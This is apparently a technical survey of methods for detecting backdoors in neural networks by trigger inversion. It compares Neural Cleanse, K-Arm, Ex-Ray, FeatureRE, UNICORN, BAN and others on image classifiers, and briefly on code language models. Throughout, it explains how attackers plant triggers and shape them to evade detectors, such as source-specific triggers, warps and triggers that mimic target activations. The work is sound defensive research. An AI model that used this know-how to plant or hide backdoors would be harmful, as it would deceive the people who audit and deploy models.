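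Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack", and that natural shortcuts did not seem to distort the contest's scores. The evidence for the second claim is limited, since only one of the 108 clean models in this round was misjudged by most detectors. The same test on an earlier round with more false alarms might have given a different result.

Natural shortcuts also appear outside image models. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied trigger inversion to language models for code that were trained normally on clean data. Natural shortcuts were common across the 44 combinations of model, task and target label tested, including in the larger models. The tasks included finding defects and repairing bugs. The triggers were ordinary names in the code, such as variable names, that happened to occur with a particular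 label in the training data. Chen and colleagues identify this bias as one cause, and found that the seven training settings they varied had little effect.

As in TrojAI, the natural triggers were weaker than planted ones. They were also harder to distinguish from clean inputs by the models' internal activations. This makes sense if a natural trigger works through features the model uses for its ordinary task. A natural shortcut can still be dangerous, because it often works on other models with the same training data or the same design. An attacker could therefore find one on a similar model, without access to the target model or its training.

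### Comparing the trigger with ordinary differences

A planted trigger and a natural shortcut can be the same size, so Liu and colleagues built Ex-Ray to compare what the triggers are made of. A natural trigger should consist mostly of the features that distinguish the source class from the target class, while a planted trigger should consist of something else. Ex-Ray needs a trigger from another detector, such as ABS or Neural Cleanse, and a few clean pictures of each class.

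In one of the network's later layers, Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of neurons that accounts for the difference between source and target pictures. When the model processes a source picture, replacing these neurons' values with those from a target picture must make it output the target label. The reverse replacement must make it output the source class. Ex-Ray then finds a second set in the same way, using source pictures with and without the trigger. If the two sets overlap enough, it classifies the trigger as natural.

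A neuron can partly belong to a set, so each set is written as a list of values between 0 and 1, called a mask. To measure the overlap between two masks, Ex-Ray takes the smaller value for each neuron, adds these up, and divides by the smaller of the two masks' totals. Suppose a layer has five neurons, and the mask for the two classes is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). A trigger with the mask (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.8) has an overlap of 1.8/1.8, or 100%, and looks natural. A trigger with the mask (1, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.2) has an overlap of 0.2/1.7, or 12%, and looks planted. Because the optimisation can be unreliable, Ex-Ray also checks whether each mask works in place of the other. If so, the trigger counts as natural even when the overlap is low.

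Simply comparing activations doesn't distinguish a backdoor from a natural shortcut. In one backdoored TrojAI model, the activations of triggered pictures were 0.59 away from those of real target pictures. In a clean model with a natural shortcut, the distance was 0.74, although a natural trigger should bring pictures closer to the target class than a backdoor trigger does. The comparison fails because the distance includes many neurons that play no part in telling the two classes apart.

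Ex-Ray tests in both directions because a trigger can also work by hiding the features of the source class, without adding any from the target. A one-way version can miss such a trigger. In the TrojAI tests, however, the two-way version was only 0.4 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the better one-way version.

The table shows how ABS performed on the TrojAI models before and after Liu and colleagues added Ex-Ray. The triggers were either polygons on the object or photo filters over the whole picture. The last column gives the accuracy of a detector that labels every model clean.

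| Round and trigger | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged | Accuracy | Calling every model clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, polygon | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 | 71.0% → 88.3% | 66.7% |
| 2, filter | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 | 62.6% → 87.4% | 66.7% |
| 3, polygon | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 | 70.2% → 87.0% | 66.7% |
| 3, filter | 213 → 149 of 252 | 334 → 39 of 504 | 52.8% → 81.2% | 66.7% |
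| 4, polygon | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 | 44.2% → 85.9% | 77.9% |
| 4, filter | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 | 53.1% → 80.9% | 58.3% |

Ex-Ray raised accuracy by 17 to 42 percentage points, almost entirely by reducing false alarms. It can only clear models that another detector has flagged, so it never finds a backdoor that detector missed, and it sometimes clears a backdoored model. For filter triggers in the third round, the share of backdoored models found fell from 85% to 59%. Ex-Ray is a poor choice in that case for a defender who worries more about missing a backdoor than about investigating a clean model.

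With Neural Cleanse as the first detector, Ex-Ray reduced the false alarms on the second-round polygon models from 332 to 73, but it also reduced the number of backdoored models found from 180 to 127. Accuracy rose from 48.3% to 73.2%, which is not much better than the 66.7% that calling every model clean would give.

Ex-Ray also makes it more practical to search for large triggers. Liu and colleagues raised the size limit in ABS to look for backdoors that combine features of two ordinary classes. ABS then flagged all five backdoored models, but also all 20 clean ones. Ex-Ray cleared 16 of the clean models and none of the backdoored ones. The samples are small, but they suggest that a defender can accept larger triggers if there is another way to rule out natural ones.

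Liu and colleagues describe one false positive and one false negative. In a clean model, two classes were so similar that almost any small disturbance could turn one into the other. The recovered trigger did not resemble the real difference between them, so Ex-Ray classified it as planted. In a backdoored model, the two classes differed mainly in having a red or a white border, and the attacker's trigger was a red polygon, so Ex-Ray classified it as natural.

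An attacker can aim for this second kind of failure. Liu and colleagues tested models in which the trigger produced activations close to those of ordinary target pictures. At the strongest setting that left the model usable, Ex-Ray still detected the backdoored model, but it also flagged 65% of the clean models used for comparison. That setting also lowered the backdoored model's clean accuracy to 82%, from 89% at the weakest setting.

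Natural shortcuts were also harder to remove than planted ones when Liu and colleagues tried unlearning on five clean and five backdoored models. Unlearning retrains a model on triggered inputs with their correct labels. For planted backdoors, the average size of the recovered trigger rose from 19 to 97, so the shortcut became much longer. For natural shortcuts, it rose only from 25.8 to 60.2, and the models lost more accuracy. A natural shortcut between similar classes may be part of how the model tells them apart, which would make it hard to remove without harming the model.

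### Is a backdoor just a strong feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that there is no general way to tell a trigger from an ordinary feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels. Every altered picture was still a plausible, correctly labeled picture of a cat, but the trained model tended to classify other things as cats when they had a hat on. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a model trained on unaltered data classify it as "tennis ball". They say the tennis ball would count as a backdoor trigger by most definitions.

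Their argument concerns a defender who has the training set and wants to find the altered pictures in it. They conclude that every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack, and they list Neural Cleanse among the defences that assume a certain kind of trigger. Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training example with that feature changes the model:

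strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the model's average output on pictures with the feature when the training set contains exactly k other pictures with it. A rare dog breed is a strong feature because each new example helps the model a lot, while sky or grass is a weak one. Khaddaj and colleagues reason that if some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, that feature would make a better trigger, and there would be no basis for singling out the attacker's.

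In TrojAI's patch tests, planted triggers worked nearly every time, while comparable natural patches stayed below 80%, so a defender could in principle separate the two by strength in those models. But the contest's organisers designed their triggers to be reliable. If an attacker accepted a success rate of 70%, the trigger would be in the same range as the natural shortcuts. The tests therefore support the assumption that planted triggers are unusually strong, but only for one set of models, and they don't refute the claim that a defender has to assume something.

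A highly effective backdoor can also be hard to detect in a network's internal features. *BAN* (2024) describes a method for splitting these features into normal and backdoor parts. For a BadNets backdoor with a 99.7% attack success rate, the method had trouble isolating the backdoor part without an added penalty on the size of the split. *BAN* also reports that several later attacks left more prominent features than BadNets did, even though BadNets is the simplest of these attacks and its small, fixed trigger is the kind that Neural Cleanse detects best.

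## Choosing which source classes to search from

Trigger inversion starts from clean pictures, and so far the defender has taken them from every class except the suspected target. Pooling the classes this way works for a universal trigger but can miss a source-specific one, because its success rate across the pooled pictures may fall below the 99% that Neural Cleanse requires.

### What a pooled search misses

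Suppose a model has ten classes of equal size and a trigger that turns class 3 into class 7 but has no effect on other classes. When the defender searches for label 7 using clean pictures from the other nine classes, the attacker's trigger flips only 11% of them to class 7. To flip 99%, the search has to find a change that also works on the other eight classes, where the backdoor provides no shortcut. The recovered trigger will therefore be about as large as the one for any clean label.

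A trigger can fall short of 99% without being this narrow. One that works on eight of the nine classes flips 89% of the pictures, and in a model with 43 labels, one that fails on just one class flips 97.6%. In these cases the search may need to add only a little to the attacker's trigger, so the target label could still stand out.

Triggers also tend to spread beyond their source class. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studied traffic-sign networks that had learned a trigger from pictures of a single class. The trigger sent 54.6% of pictures from all classes to the target label, and this rose to 95.8% when the network had learned it from ten classes. The network seemed to recognise the trigger separately from the sign, since it gave the target label to at least 98.7% of pictures that contained the trigger but no traffic sign.

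Tang and colleagues then made backdoors with very little of this leakage. Their triggers worked on about 97% of pictures from the source class but on only 4.7% to 12.1% of pictures from other classes. They ran the original Neural Cleanse code on 1,376 traffic-sign models with triggers like these. The anomaly index was above 2 for 89 of the 1,376 target labels (6.5%) and for 5.4% of the clean labels, so the test picked out the target barely better than chance.

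### Searching every pair

The defender can instead search each pair of source class and target label separately, using clean pictures from the source class alone. Write δ(s→t) for the size of the smallest change that sends every clean picture of class s to label t. If a trigger T works reliably on class s, it is one of the changes that do this, so

δ(s→t) ≤ |T|

This restores the bound that the pooled search lost, but a model with N labels has N(N − 1) pairs. That is 90 searches for 10 labels, 1,806 for 43 and 1,644,806 for the 1,283 labels of the YouTube Face model. At the 14.6 seconds that each pooled search took on that model, searching every pair would take about 278 days on one graphics processor. (This is arithmetic, not a measured time.)

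Searching pairs also makes natural shortcuts a bigger problem. A change that sends every other class to t also sends class s there, so δ(s→t) can never be larger than δ(any→t), whether t is a clean label or the attacker's target. For example, turning a 3 into an 8 takes a smaller change than turning every digit into an 8. The search now has to distinguish the attacker's trigger from the smallest changes between similar classes, and with 1,806 pairs there are many chances for one of those changes to be very small.

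Wang and colleagues tested the pairwise search on one MNIST backdoor, which affected a single pair of digits. They reported that their usual outlier test, applied to the pairs, detected the backdoor. This was an easy case because ten digits give only 90 pairs.

For larger models, Neural Cleanse suggested that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could reduce the extra computation from a factor of N to log N, and left the evaluation to future work. For YouTube Face, that would mean roughly 13,000 searches, or a little over two days. But it is not obvious how such an algorithm would work. If the defender splits nine possible source classes into groups of five and four, the attacker's trigger flips only 20% or 25% of the group that contains the true source. The trigger doesn't reach 99% on either group, so the defender would need a weaker signal to decide which group to keep.

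### Narrowing down the pairs

K-Arm repeatedly switches to the most promising search. Its candidates are the N pooled searches plus one search for each pair of source and target classes, which makes 529 for a model with 23 labels. Shen and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a TrojAI model with that many labels within 15 hours.

K-Arm's quick test on clean pictures is stricter for pairs than for pooled searches. It keeps a pair only if the target label's score ranks in the top quarter of all labels on at least 90% of the source class's clean pictures. For a pooled search, 65% of the pictures is enough.

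To distinguish backdoors from natural shortcuts, K-Arm also searches each promising pair of classes in the opposite direction. If two classes are similar, a small change should turn either into the other, but a backdoor usually creates a shortcut in one direction only. In one clean TrojAI model, K-Arm found a small pattern that turned one traffic sign into another, and a pattern of similar size that turned the second sign into the first. In a model with a backdoor from class 13 to class 1, turning class 1 into class 13 was much harder. K-Arm therefore ranks pairs by how much better the search is going in one direction than in the other.

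In rounds two to four of TrojAI, K-Arm with the quick test classified 75% to 80% of the models correctly. Adding the symmetry check raised this to between 89% and 91%, with an average time of 204 to 341 seconds per model. The check assumes that the attacker planted a backdoor in only one direction. Two backdoors that swap a pair of classes would look symmetric, much like a natural shortcut.

Shen and colleagues also tested six ImageNet models with source-specific backdoors and seven clean models. Each model's 1,000 labels give 999,000 pairs, and Neural Cleanse could not finish. K-Arm alone classified 85% of the models correctly and took about a day for each. Adding the quick test cut the time to about half an hour with no loss of accuracy. Adding the symmetry check as well raised accuracy to 100% and took just over an hour per model. The neuron-based detector ABS also classified every model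 correctly, but took four and a half days for each. Thirteen models are too few to establish an error rate, but the results show that a defender can search pairs in a model with 1,000 labels.

In *BEAGLE*, Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tested scanners on universal and source-specific patches, using 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each. The accuracy of Neural Cleanse fell from 88% on universal patches to 53% on source-specific ones, close to chance. ABS fell only from 93% to 83%, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to its scanning each pair of labels. Their own scanners reached 98% and 90%, but building them required ten pictures containing the trigger for each type of attack, taken from other backdoored models. A defender facing a new type of attack may have no such pictures.

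### Confined triggers in recent tests

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, isolated the effect of leakage by testing the same triggers in two versions, one that leaked to other classes and one mostly confined to its source class. The models classified CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows how often each detector both detected the backdoor and identified the correct target label, first for the leaky version and then for the confined one.

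| Trigger | Neural Cleanse (pooled) | PT-RED (pairs) | MMBD-CSO (no source pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 94% → 48% | 10% → 12% | 96% → 70% |
| Chessboard pattern | 70% → 42% | 100% → 90% | 78% → 66% |
| Single pixel | 78% → 10% | 100% → 84% | 100% → 94% |
| Blended pattern | 60% → 48% | 90% → 78% | 84% → 78% |
| Clean models cleared | 72% | 62% | 96% |

PT-RED, a 2022 method, searches each pair of source and target classes for the smallest pattern to add to a picture. When the trigger was confined to particular source classes, PT-RED lost much less accuracy than Neural Cleanse on the chessboard pattern and the single pixel, as expected of a search that uses only the source class. On the blended pattern, both lost 12 percentage points. PT-RED's failure on the patch has little to do with source classes, because it also missed every universal patch. It looks for a pattern added to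 the existing pixels, whereas a patch replaces them. PT-RED also flagged 38% of the clean models, and it was given 100 clean pictures per class, while Neural Cleanse was given ten.

MMBD-CSO does not require choosing a source class. For each label, the original MMBD method constructs an input from scratch to maximise the gap between that label's score and the next highest. A backdoor should allow an unusually large gap, but a class with very distinctive features can also produce one. In MMBD-CSO, Yang and colleagues therefore penalise the constructed input if its activations resemble those of ordinary pictures of that class.

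Yang and colleagues explain their penalty with a simple linear classifier, in which a label's score for an input y is w·y. The weights w are a sum of that label's training examples, each with its own multiplier. If y has to be perpendicular to all of those examples, the score of a clean label is exactly zero. The target label's weights also include triggered pictures from another class, so some of its score remains. Deep networks don't fit this model exactly, but the penalty helped in practice. With a confined single-pixel trigger, MMBD was right 20% of the time on its own and 94% with the penalty.

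The results were worse on traffic signs, where the trigger worked on seven source classes. MMBD-CSO detected 58% of the confined patches and 44% of the confined chessboard patterns, while Neural Cleanse detected 44% and 18%. PT-RED detected 18% and 20%, and wrongly flagged 58% of the clean models. A likely cause of these false alarms is that many traffic signs look alike. The number of class pairs can't explain them, because PT-RED flagged none of the clean models trained on 40 classes of ordinary photographs.

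All these figures are probably low for backdoors in general, because Yang and colleagues used the faintest backdoors that still worked reliably. Each set contained only ten backdoored and ten clean models, which they scanned five times with different random starts.

*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) still uses a pooled search to check versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, for backdoors. For each possible target, it looks for one faint change that makes the model assign every picture in an unlabelled collection to that target. The pictures are deliberately unrelated to the model's classes, so the defender can't sort them by source class. A trigger that depends on features of its source class may have little effect on these pictures.

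### Looking for the attacker's pictures

Source-specific triggers are also a problem for defences that examine pictures for triggers. Activation clustering checks whether one class's training pictures form two separate groups inside the network. STRIP overlays an incoming picture on others and checks whether the network's answer stays suspiciously constant. SentiNet cuts out the part of a picture that determined the answer and pastes it onto other pictures. All three methods rely on the trigger dominating the rest of the picture, which a source-specific trigger does not do.

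Tang and colleagues proposed a statistical detector, SCAn, that does not rely on this dominance. The table gives false alarm rates on traffic signs when each method is set to catch 95% of attacks. Neural Cleanse, activation clustering and SCAn test whole classes here, and the other two test single pictures.

| Defence | Universal trigger | Source-specific trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% |
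| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% |
| SentiNet | 0.08% | 82.6% |
| STRIP | 1.82% | 75.4% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0.15% |

SCAn treats the network's internal activations for a picture as the sum of an identity, which is the same for every picture of a class, and a variation, such as lighting or pose. It assumes that variation follows the same distribution in every class, much as different people's faces turn and smile in similar ways. The defender estimates this distribution from clean pictures. SCAn then tests whether the activations for each class in the training set fit one identity or two. The target class should fit two, because it contains its own pictures and the attacker's relabelled ones.

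The test statistic measures how much closer the pictures lie to two centres than to one, in units of ordinary variation. Suppose each picture has a single activation value, the ordinary variance is 1, and six pictures have values of −1, 0, 1, 5, 6 and 7. Their squared distances from the overall mean add up to 58. If we split them into two groups of three and measure from each group's mean instead, the total falls to 4, an improvement of 54. For a clean class with values of −1, −1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, the best split improves the fit by only 3. Two centres fit any class slightly better than one, so SCAn flags a class only if its improvement is extreme compared with the other classes.

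This test requires pictures that contain the attacker's trigger. In the main experiments, these were in the training set, which SCAn examined along with a smaller set of clean pictures (as little as 0.3% of the whole dataset was enough). SCAn can also examine pictures as users submit them, but Tang and colleagues estimate that it needs about 50 triggered ones before it becomes reliable. A defender who has only the model and some clean pictures can measure the same activations, but every class will contain a single group, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

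### A different target for each class

A backdoor can also send each class to a different label, as in the 2017 digit models that classified each triggered digit as the next one. Every class is then a source and every label is a target. A pooled search for any one label fails because the trigger sends only one of the other classes to that label.

Searching pairs solves this problem, but if the defender then keeps only the smallest trigger for each label, no label stands out. Comparing all the pairs works better because only N of the N(N − 1) pairs have a backdoor. That is 11% for ten labels and 2.4% for 43, so the median trigger size is still that of a clean pair. With three labels, half of the pairs have a backdoor and the comparison fails.

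*DeBackdoor* (2025) takes clean pictures from a single source class, searches for a trigger for each possible target, and judges the model by the most successful trigger rather than by a comparison. Its score is a smoothed version of the attack success rate, and a score above 95% normally means a backdoor. This test works with any number of targets. Because every class is a source in this kind of attack, one source class should be enough, so a defender could check a model with 43 labels in 42 searches instead of 1,806.

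*DeBackdoor* reports an AUC of 1.00 in all six cases where each class had its own target. The tests covered two kinds of trigger, one that slightly warps the picture (WaNet) and one that adds faint noise (LIRA), in models that classify digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10 images. The defender had to specify the general form of the trigger in advance.

Some threshold therefore separates the backdoored models from the clean ones, but the defender has to choose it. The warping backdoors had average scores of at least 97.8%, well above the usual threshold. The noise backdoors averaged only 67.8% on CIFAR-10 and 59.3% on traffic signs, so a threshold of 95% would miss many of them. The clean models' average scores are identical to those listed for backdoors with a single target. If these clean scores come from the pooled search, they may understate how well a trigger can do on a clean model when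 it has to move only one class, in which case the true gap between clean and backdoored models would be narrower.

K-Arm might also detect these backdoors. It searches pairs of classes and compares the smallest trigger it finds with a fixed size (300 pixels for the TrojAI models), so other small triggers in the same model would not hide the backdoor. Shen and colleagues did not include this kind of backdoor in their main experiments.

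## Searching for triggers that are not a fixed patch

Choosing the right source class does not help if the search cannot represent the trigger. Neural Cleanse and K-Arm look for one pattern that covers the same pixels in every picture, but a trigger can also bend the whole picture slightly, change its colours, or vary from picture to picture.

### What a mask and a pattern can express

The stamping formula, x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ, computes each new pixel from the old pixel in the same place. Plotting the new value against the old one gives the same straight line, with slope 1 − m, for every picture.

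No mask and pattern can reproduce a warp, because a warp moves parts of the picture and so makes each new pixel depend on its neighbours. Suppose a warp shifts everything one pixel to the right. Two pictures both have the value 0.5 at some position, but the pixel to its left is black (0) in the first picture and white (1) in the second. After the warp, the value at that position is 0 in the first picture and 1 in the second. The stamping formula gives the same value, 0.5(1 − m) + mΔ, for both pictures, whatever the mask m and pattern Δ are.

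Neural Cleanse can also miss a photo filter for other reasons. A filter that raises contrast multiplies pixel values by more than 1, but the multiplier in Neural Cleanse's formula, 1 − m, is never above 1. Many filters also treat red, green and blue differently, while Neural Cleanse uses one mask value for all three. Even a filter that fits the formula changes every pixel, so the penalty on mask size makes the search less likely to find it.

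A faint blend, which mixes every picture with the same second picture in a fixed proportion, does fit the formula, with a mask that has the same value everywhere. But a 10% blend over a 32-by-32 picture has a mask total of 102. This is larger than the total for a typical trigger recovered from the traffic-sign model published with Neural Cleanse, so the blend would not stand out as small. The search may still succeed if a small part of the blend is enough to activate the backdoor.

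With a sample-specific trigger, the change that works on one picture may do nothing to another. There may then be no single small change that sends every picture to the target label. Without such a change, the bound on δ(any→t) no longer holds, even though the attacker can redirect pictures of every class.

### Searches built for one kind of trigger

In *BEAGLE*, Cheng and colleagues also compared scanners on two Instagram filters and on WaNet, a warp that people can hardly see. The table includes the earlier results for universal patches. Guessing would score about 50%.

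| Scanner | Universal patch | Nashville filter | Toaster filter | Warp (WaNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 88% | 55% | 45% | 65% |
| ABS, patch setting | 93% | 68% | 58% | 65% |
| ABS, filter setting | 80% | 90% | 60% | 55% |
| BEAGLE | 98% | 93% | 88% | 95% |

In its filter setting, the neuron-based detector ABS searches for one linear change of colour instead of a mask and a pattern. This suits the Nashville filter, which changes the values in a colour channel, but not the Toaster filter, which has a more complicated effect. The setting also made ABS worse at detecting patches.

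For one WaNet model, Neural Cleanse recovered a trigger so large that it could have been an ordinary feature of the target class. For example, pasting a large cat onto a picture will make most classifiers label it "cat". Cheng and colleagues suggest that pictures with the attacker's trigger occupy a small, isolated region, and that gradient descent from a clean picture tends to lead towards the much larger region of ordinary pictures of the target class. The region of triggered pictures is even smaller when slight changes to the trigger stop it from working.

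A defender can run a separate search for each known kind of trigger, as many TrojAI teams did. Before each round, the organisers told the teams what kinds of trigger to expect, how large they were and where they might appear, but a defender with a downloaded model doesn't have this information.

BEAGLE uses a more flexible formula for triggers that affect the whole picture. Each new pixel is a weighted sum of the nine old pixels in the 3-by-3 block around it, plus a constant. A filter that treats each pixel separately needs only the central weight, while a slight shift of the picture puts weight on a neighbouring pixel. The search learns the weights and constant separately for every position and colour channel, so a 32-by-32 colour picture requires 30,720 numbers, compared with 4,096 for Neural Cleanse.

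This flexibility also makes it easier to find changes that work on clean models. On CIFAR-10 models, the original ABS recovered triggers with an average attack success rate of 42% for WaNet models and 20% for clean ones. With BEAGLE's formula, the rates rose to 94% and 80%. The average gap between the two groups narrowed from 22 percentage points to 14, but detection accuracy still rose from 58% to 93% because most clean models stayed below the 88% cut-off. BEAGLE uses its example pictures with the trigger to learn what range of weights to expect.

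### A shared slice of feature space

Triggered pictures may have little in common as pixels but still produce something in common inside the network. In 2022, Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, built a search on this idea, called FeatureRE. (This is a different group from the one behind Neural Cleanse.)

They split the network in two at its last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns a picture x into a list of activations, a = A(x), and the second part, B, turns the activations into label scores. They observed that in a backdoored model, certain neurons take nearly the same values on every triggered picture, and that when they do, the model outputs the target label whatever values the other neurons take.

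Suppose there are three neurons, and the third has the value 5 whenever the trigger is present. Three triggered pictures might produce the values (2, 7, 5), (0, 1, 5) and (9, 3, 5). These points all lie on the plane where the third value is 5. Wang and colleagues call the equivalent in a real network a hyperplane, although a hyperplane normally has only one dimension fewer than the full space, and fixing the values of many neurons removes more than one.

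FeatureRE looks for a change to the picture, F, and a mask over the neurons, m, that together describe such a slice:

minimise over F and m: average of −ln p_t[B((1 − m)·a + m·v)]

Here v is the average of A(F(x)) over the clean pictures, a comes from clean pictures without the change, and p_t is the probability of the suspected label t. The objective therefore takes the activations of a clean picture, replaces those under the mask with the values that F typically produces, and checks whether the model now outputs t. The search also has to satisfy three limits:

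- F(x) stays close to x, so that the change is not conspicuous.
- The activations under the mask vary little from one changed picture to the next.
- The mask covers at most about 5% of the feature space.

F is a neural network that takes a picture and returns an altered one, so it can warp a picture, recolour it, or add a different pattern each time. Because F has to produce the values in v from real pictures, the search cannot return activations that no picture would cause. FeatureRE flags a label if the recovered backdoor succeeds more than 80% of the time, so it does not need to compare labels with one another.

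With ten clean pictures per class, FeatureRE classified 93% of the models correctly on average. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 98% for patches, 93% for filters, 93% for WaNet and 95% for a sample-specific trigger. K-Arm's accuracy was 100% for patches but only 50%, 73% and 55% for the other three, in the same order. On ImageNet, FeatureRE detected four of five models with another sample-specific trigger and correctly classified all five clean models as clean.

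Accuracy was much lower with fewer than ten pictures per class, probably because F then fits those pictures too closely. Average accuracy was also lower when the network was split at the ninth convolutional layer (86.5%) than at the last one (94.75%), where Wang and colleagues expect the features to be better separated.

### Learning the space as well as the trigger

A change that affects every pixel may be small in another description of the picture. For example, faint, regular stripes alter the whole picture but change only one term if we write the picture as a sum of waves. A mask and a pattern could describe that trigger compactly if they acted on the waves instead of the pixels.

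Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, extended the stamping formula in this way:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·Δ)

The function φ translates a picture into another description, and φ⁻¹ translates it back. If φ leaves the picture unchanged, this is the formula from Neural Cleanse. The defender does not know which description makes the trigger small, so UNICORN learns φ and φ⁻¹ as two neural networks, P and Q, while it searches for m and Δ. It minimises the usual cross-entropy for the suspected label under four conditions:

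- Translating a clean picture with P and back with Q nearly restores it.
- The mask covers less than 10% of the new description.
- The triggered picture looks similar to the original, with a score above 0.85 on a standard measure of visual similarity.
- The trigger acts through activations that work independently of the picture's ordinary content.

The search enforces the last condition by learning a second mask, m′, over the neurons. It combines the activations under m′ from a triggered picture with all the other activations from a different, clean picture. The model should still output t for this mixture. Wang and colleagues tested this idea on a model with a patch backdoor. They replaced the ordinary activations with those of 100 random clean pictures, and the model still gave the target label 95.3% of the time.

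With this condition, the triggers recovered in one network design had an average attack success rate of 94.3% on new pictures, compared with 64.6% without it. The search has so many adjustable parts that it can apparently find changes that work on the pictures it was given but have little to do with the backdoor.

The triggers UNICORN recovered had an average success rate of 95.60% across eight kinds of trigger and 11 combinations of dataset and network. This rate does not measure how often UNICORN detects a backdoor. A search that recovered an effective trigger from every backdoored model would still be a poor detector if it also recovered one from every clean model.

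Wang and colleagues report detection results separately, for sets of 20 backdoored and 20 clean models. UNICORN classified 95% of the models correctly when the trigger acted directly on the pixels, 97.5% for filters and 92.5% for warps. Neural Cleanse got 95%, 52.5% and 67.5% respectively, so UNICORN improved on it only for filters and warps. K-Arm did best on the pixel triggers, with no errors.

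### Separating the ordinary features first

FeatureRE and UNICORN both require guessing a target label before searching for its trigger. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces BTI-DBF, which starts instead with the features the model needs for its proper task and so requires knowing only the correct labels.

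The first step looks for a mask over the network's last layer of features, so that the features under the mask give the correct label and the remaining ones do not:

minimise over m: loss(m·a, y) − loss((1 − m)·a, y)

Here a is the list of features for a clean picture, y is its correct label, and the loss is the cross-entropy after the final classification layer. BTI-DBF then trains a network to generate triggered pictures by keeping the features under the mask nearly unchanged and altering the others as much as possible. The defender can use these pictures to repair the model, or to learn how to remove the trigger from incoming pictures.

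*BAN* describes a flaw in the first step. If the mask includes every feature, the first loss is small because the model works normally, and the second loss is large because the final layer receives only zeros. The search can therefore reach a low value without separating any features.

This is roughly what happened with a BadNets backdoor. The mask total reached 8,054 out of a possible 8,192, and the loss on the remaining features was 2.17. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, so the high loss probably means the remaining features contained almost no information, not that they led the model to the wrong label.

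Adding a penalty on the size of the mask reduced the total to 2,259. But the loss on the remaining features was only 0.26, compared with 0.21 on those under the mask. The penalty kept the mask from filling up, but it did not cleanly isolate the backdoor, because both sets of features still gave the correct label on clean pictures.

The penalty nevertheless greatly improved detection. In tests on 20 models per attack, the original BTI-DBF detected 25% of the BadNets models, none of the blend models and 35% of the warp models. With the penalty, it detected 90%, 100% and 90%. The original version already detected at least 95% of the models with sample-specific or colour-rounding triggers, whose features are easier to separate from ordinary ones.

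### Disturbing the neurons

BAN, which stands for "backdoors activated by adversarial neuron noise", searches for a change to the network instead of a change to the picture. It multiplies each neuron's weights and bias by numbers close to 1, chosen to make the model as wrong as possible on clean pictures:

maximise over δ and ξ: loss with weights (1 + δ)·w and biases (1 + ξ)·b, with δ and ξ at most ε

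If ε is 0.3, for example, a weight of 2 can increase to at most 2.6. The resulting errors should be spread over many labels in a clean model, but in a backdoored model many inputs should be misclassified as the target label, because the shortcut to that label is an easy way to increase the loss. The defender is still searching for a shortcut, but by changing the weights, and so doesn't have to describe the trigger.

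The results varied a lot between random starts, so BAN adds a second step. It finds a feature mask with BTI-DBF's objective and the size penalty, then gives the disturbed model only the features outside the mask. In backdoored models, this lowered accuracy on clean pictures much more than the noise alone did, while in clean models the mask made little difference. BAN flags a model if the wrong answers concentrate on one label.

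BAN is fast because it does not need a separate search for each label. On one CIFAR-10 network it took 56 seconds, compared with 77 for BTI-DBF and 298 for FeatureRE. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet it took about 19 minutes, compared with 97 for BTI-DBF. For detection it used clean pictures equal in number to 1% of the training set, which is 500 for CIFAR-10. It identifies the target label but does not recover a trigger. Its repair method does not need one and reuses the neuron noise instead.

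### How the searches compare

*BAN* compared these methods in 2024 on CIFAR-10 models with three network designs. The table shows the share of models that each method flagged as backdoored. It combines the three designs, so each row covers 60 models. The BTI-DBF results are for the version with the size penalty.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF with penalty | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
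| Patch (BadNets) | 93% | 77% | 82% | 88% | 98% |
| Blend | 98% | 80% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 57% | 78% | 92% | 80% | 98% |
| Sample-specific (IAD) | 0% | 62% | 73% | 90% | 98% |
| Colour rounding (Bpp) | 15% | 55% | 67% | 83% | 97% |
| None (clean model) | 0% | 17% | 33% | 15% | 0% |

Neural Cleanse detected none of the sample-specific triggers, as expected from the stamping formula. But it detected more patches and blends than FeatureRE, UNICORN or BTI-DBF, and it never flagged a clean model. A defender who replaced it with one of those three would catch more unusual triggers, but would also miss more of the simplest ones and investigate more clean models. Running both kinds of search would catch some of the missed patches but would not remove the false alarms.

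FeatureRE and UNICORN did worse in this comparison than in their own papers. On the same type of network, FeatureRE detected 15 of 20 models with the sample-specific trigger, down from 19 of 20 in 2022. UNICORN wrongly flagged a third of the clean models, up from one in 20 in its own tests. Both methods depend on several thresholds, and values that suit one collection of models may not suit another. The comparison also might not have gotten the best performance out of the older methods.

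A harder test combined sample-specific and source-specific triggers, with features close to those of clean pictures. Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN detected none of the 20 models, while BTI-DBF with the penalty and BAN detected all 20. FeatureRE failed although it had done well on sample-specific triggers that worked for every class.

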